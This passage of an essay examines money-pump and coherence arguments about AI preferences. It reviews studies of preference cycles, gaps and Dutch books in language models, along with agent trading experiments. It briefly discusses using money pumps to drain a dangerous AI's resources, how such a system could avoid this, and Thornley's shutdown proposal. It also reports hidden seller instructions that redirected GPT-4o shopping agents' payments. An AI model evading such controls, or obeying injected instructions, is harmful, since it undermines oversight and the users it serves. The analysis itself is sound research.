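Bales doubts that the process would make an agent's preferences fully consistent. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can give a board of three the same cyclic preferences as Gustafsson's democrat. Presumably these cycles rarely do much harm, or majority voting has advantages that outweigh the harm. Bales also cites evidence that many animals come closer than humans to satisfying the axioms. A more intelligent agent can draw finer distinctions, so it has more preferences to keep consistent.

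He also argues that the benefits of being unexploitable are small. An exploiter has to know the system's preferences, want to exploit them, and have the right goods to offer. Someone who can do all this could probably also lie to the system, threaten it, or trade on better information, and orderly preferences don't protect against any of those.

Becoming unexploitable also has drawbacks. It takes effort that developers could use elsewhere, and maximizing expected utility over a very detailed model of the world takes an impractical amount of computation. The system may also have a reason not to give its successors orderly preferences. Suppose an AI that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is designing a successor. It could remove the cycle by making the successor prefer A to C. But the successor would then pay to replace C with A, which the original system would regard as paying to make things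 worse.

Bales concludes that the threat of exploitation may push AI systems towards expected utility maximization, mostly in situations where exploitation is likely, but need not make them full expected utility maximizers. This weaker claim may be enough for some purposes. One worry is that people couldn't use a system's inconsistencies to stop it, and for that to be true, the system needs to avoid only the money pumps that people could find and carry out.

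He also questions how informative the conclusion would be. A system that pays a penny per trade to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for an apple may have cyclic preferences, or it may want a banana at the second moment, a carrot at the third and an apple at the fourth, in which case it is maximizing utility. Without some limit on what a system may care about, any behaviour fits the theory. Maurice's holiday raised the same problem about how finely to divide the options.

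### Where the pressure would come from

Bales's objections leave open how strong the pressure is, and this depends partly on whether a system can decline the exchanges it meets.

A shopping agent that holds its user's money can decline a bad offer, though it then returns without the goods. An adversary can exploit it more easily by spreading a series of offers over many conversations, because a language model may have no record of the earlier ones. Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that language models are bound to be exploitable in this way, because they choose words by how likely those words are to come next rather than choosing actions by how good the results would be.

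Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 when asked whether horse A will win a race, 0.4 for horse B, and 0.8 for "A or B". If it always gives the likelier answer, it will answer no, no and yes. Something similar could happen with choices. If a model gives equal probability to each of the three rankings held by the democrat's voters, its likelier answers for the three pairs are A over B, B over C, and C over A.

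Goldstein accepts that the result may not hold within a single conversation, where the model can take its earlier answers into account. A model that starts afresh each time can decline every trade, but it doesn't know that the trades form a series. Its losses would therefore not count as a money pump in the usual sense, which requires the agent to know which trades are coming. The simplest protection may be outside the model, such as a record of past trades or a spending limit. Goldstein also suggests that people might stop dangerous AI systems by using money pumps to drain their resources. This would work only while a system kept accepting the trades, and a system capable enough to be dangerous could presumably keep its own record of them.

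In a market, a trading system can usually decline by not placing an order, which costs it whatever profit it misses. A system that has to quote prices to anyone who asks is closer to de Finetti's bettor. It can still protect itself by setting its selling prices above its buying prices, though customers may then go elsewhere.

An AI system can't decline its own training. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes training a language model against a small trader network. The model gives probabilities for a batch of related statements, and the trader looks for a set of bets at those prices that guarantees a profit. Training makes the trader better at finding such bets and adjusts the model to reduce the profit. The model can't refuse the bets, although it may give a lower and an upper price instead of one probability. This differs from ordinary compulsory exchange because the model owns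 nothing it could lose, and the trader's profit is only a number used to adjust the model.

In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes similar penalties for inconsistent probabilities and for choices that violate GARP, a test that economists apply to grocery purchases. He considers using money pump indices for the GARP penalty, but notes that they can jump when a choice changes only slightly, which makes them awkward to train on. He also stresses that a model could pass every such test and still have terrible beliefs and goals.

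Training of this kind could remove cyclic preferences even if no one exploited the model. Its effect on preferential gaps would depend on which answers it allowed. If the model always had to pick one of two options, training might teach it to behave as if it had no gaps. A designer who wanted to keep the gaps, as Thornley does in his shutdown proposal, would have to make sure the training allowed them.

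Finally, a system could lose resources through its own successive choices. Suppose a coding agent prefers library A to B, B to C, and C to A, and rewrites a program whenever it thinks of a version it prefers. Nobody is exploiting it, and it could keep the current version, but it uses computing time on every rewrite. Its developer would have a good reason to fix this. An agent that merely couldn't rank the libraries could keep the one it had, so developers have much more reason here to remove cycles in an agent's preferences than gaps.

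### Cycles in language models' choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between paired outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options. In the largest models, the chance that preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle was below 1%. If a model tossed a coin for each pair, the chance would be 25%.

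These choices had no consequences, but in *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the task they chose, such as answering one of two questions or starting one of two pieces of office work. More capable models again had fewer cycles. The correlation between capability and cycling was −0.67 for the questions and weaker for the office work. The models had to pick one of the two tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how often they would have refused both.

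Other tests have found more inconsistency. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and 3 and found violations of transitivity only in the versions tuned for chat. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five newer models and found that a single ranking fitted 36 of 60 sets of choices, including 10 of the 12 from GPT-5.2.

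A model might give inconsistent answers because it has one ranking and sometimes makes mistakes, or because it has no single ranking. To tell these apart, in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models (models anyone can download) to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might hit. A model with one ranking and random error that picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. The models fell short of this standard by more than chance could explain, even when the wording and the order of the options stayed the same.

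A shortfall like this doesn't always involve a cycle, but some did. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of several orderly rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking did. The number of rankings varied with the subject. Gemma 4 31B's choices required only one for the car dilemmas but about three for the jokes.

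If a model uses a different ranking each time someone asks, it resembles Rabinowicz's married couple, each of whom has orderly preferences, more than it resembles the candidate. A trader might still profit from it, but the argument against cyclic preferences assumes that the agent's preferences stay fixed throughout the series of trades. To test this assumption, researchers would need to check whether a model keeps the same ranking for a whole conversation.

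In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested models on all four axioms and found that the models complied more often when they generated a chain of reasoning before answering. They also report a reversed endowment effect. An agent with this pattern would pay more for a mug than it would ask when selling it, so a trader could sell it the mug, buy it back for less, and repeat. The agent could refuse both trades, but at its own prices each would be worth accepting.

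### What a choice between A and B hides

Mazeika and colleagues told their models to respond with only "A" or "B". If the clarinettist faced her choice in this format, she would have to name law or the orchestra, and her answer would look like a preference. If she gave different answers on different days, she would look indifferent. The test would not reveal her preferential gap in either case.

Mazeika and colleagues used decisiveness as a rough measure of completeness, and found that larger models were more decisive. But an agent can be decisive without having a preference. For example, the clarinettist may always choose to keep her current job. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measures only whether the model's answer is one of the options offered, so its measure can't detect gaps in preferences either.

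Adding a neutral answer can make a model's apparent preferences disappear. In one experiment in *Utility Engineering*, GPT-4o appeared to value human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, had GPT-4o compare the same countries on two scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that answer for every pair.

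In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare abstract values such as truthfulness and privacy, with "Equal Preference" and "Depends" as additional answers. Between 48.2% and 100% of each model's responses were neutral. The remaining decisive answers better predicted what the models chose in detailed dilemmas where they had to pick a side. For one Llama model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, many models gave so many that the correlation fell to around zero or below.

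A model's ranking is not always a product of forcing it to choose. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) studied which sources models trust when two sources disagree, and added "Can't be answered" as an option. Most models still picked a side more often than not. Their preferences between types of source remained transitive, and 11 of 13 models ranked the types in the same order as they had without the option.

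Models may also fail to use a neutral answer when they should. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave four models sets of preferences to reason about, and sometimes none of the listed options was correct. Three models chose "none of the above" in 56% to 61% of those cases, and the fourth did so in 3%. The preferences weren't the models' own, but the result suggests that a low rate of neutral answers is weak evidence that a model has no gaps in its own preferences.

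A neutral answer also doesn't show whether a model is indifferent or has a gap in its preferences. GPT-4o's "No preference" may mean that it values lives in two countries equally, or that it doesn't rank them at all. Researchers could test this by asking it to compare 100 lives in one country with 101 in the other. If it still had no preference, it would have a gap.

### Forecasts as betting odds

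Language models often give probabilities that allow a Dutch book. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models how likely a stock's next daily return was to fall in various ranges. They calculated the largest profit someone could guarantee by betting against the answers. One model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges, and 0.8167 to the two combined. At those odds, a trader could buy tickets paying $1 on each separate range, sell one on the combined range, and gain about 3.3 cents whatever happened.

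The average guaranteed profit per dollar staked was about 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B and 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed far less in accuracy. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase a model's incoherence tenfold.

Andrews and Sarkar didn't offer the models any bets, so no model lost money. They treated each probability as a price at which the model would both buy and sell, as de Finetti did. They asked each question in a separate session, so the model couldn't check its answers against one another.

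Their measure also shows how much protection a right to refuse would give. The guaranteed profit per dollar staked equals the smallest margin for which the probabilities could be made coherent without changing any of them by more than that margin. So if the model bought tickets only at prices at least that far below its stated probabilities, and sold them only at prices at least that far above, no set of bets could guarantee it a loss. In the example above, a margin of about 1.1 cents on each ticket would be enough. For Mistral Small 3.2, the margin would average about 20 cents, which would protect it from Dutch books but require it to turn down a great many reasonable bets.

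### AI agents that buy and sell

When AI agents have traded in experiments, they have lost money for more ordinary reasons than money pumps. In Anthropic's Project Vend (2025), the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set the prices and could refuse any request. Customers still talked it into giving discounts and giving away goods, including a tungsten cube. It sold other metal cubes at a loss because it quoted prices without checking what the cubes had cost. It also didn't take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that it could have bought for $15.

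When an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers qualified for its staff discount, the model said it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. This looks like a failure to stick to a plan. There is no sign of cyclic preferences in the episode, and the other losses came from persuasion and poor information.

Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace (2025) simulated a market in which AI agents shopped on behalf of 100 customers and dealt with agents for 300 businesses. The shopping agents could compare offers before paying, but they tended to accept the first one they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as a better offer. Some sellers also put hidden instructions in their messages. Under the strongest of these attacks, agents running on GPT-4o sent all their payments to the dishonest sellers, while agents running on Claude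 Sonnet 4 resisted. The agents that lost out had been free to buy elsewhere, and orderly preferences wouldn't have protected them. Developers have since replaced the models in both experiments, so newer agents may trade better.

Work by Chadwick and colleagues from 2025 seems to come closest to running a money pump on a language model. Andrews reports that they constructed Dutch books and money pumps from models' incoherent probabilities and intransitive preferences, but he doesn't say whether the models could decline the trades. No published study appears to have run a true money pump on a current model, which would require giving the model something to keep, telling it every offer in advance, and leaving it free to refuse.

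The upfront pump would suit such an experiment. Researchers would first need to find a model with a stable cycle, A over B, B over C and C over A. They would then give it A, describe all three offers, and see what it ended up with:

| Final holding | How the model probably chose |
|---|---|
| A− | It predicted its later choices and paid to avoid them |
| B | It refused to pay, then followed its preferences |
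| C | It treated each offer as the last |
| A | It stuck to a plan of refusing everything |

A model trained on text about money pumps might recognize the offers as one and refuse them for that reason alone. Researchers could check for this by disguising the offers as an ordinary task, such as choosing between suppliers, as long as they still told the model about every offer in advance.
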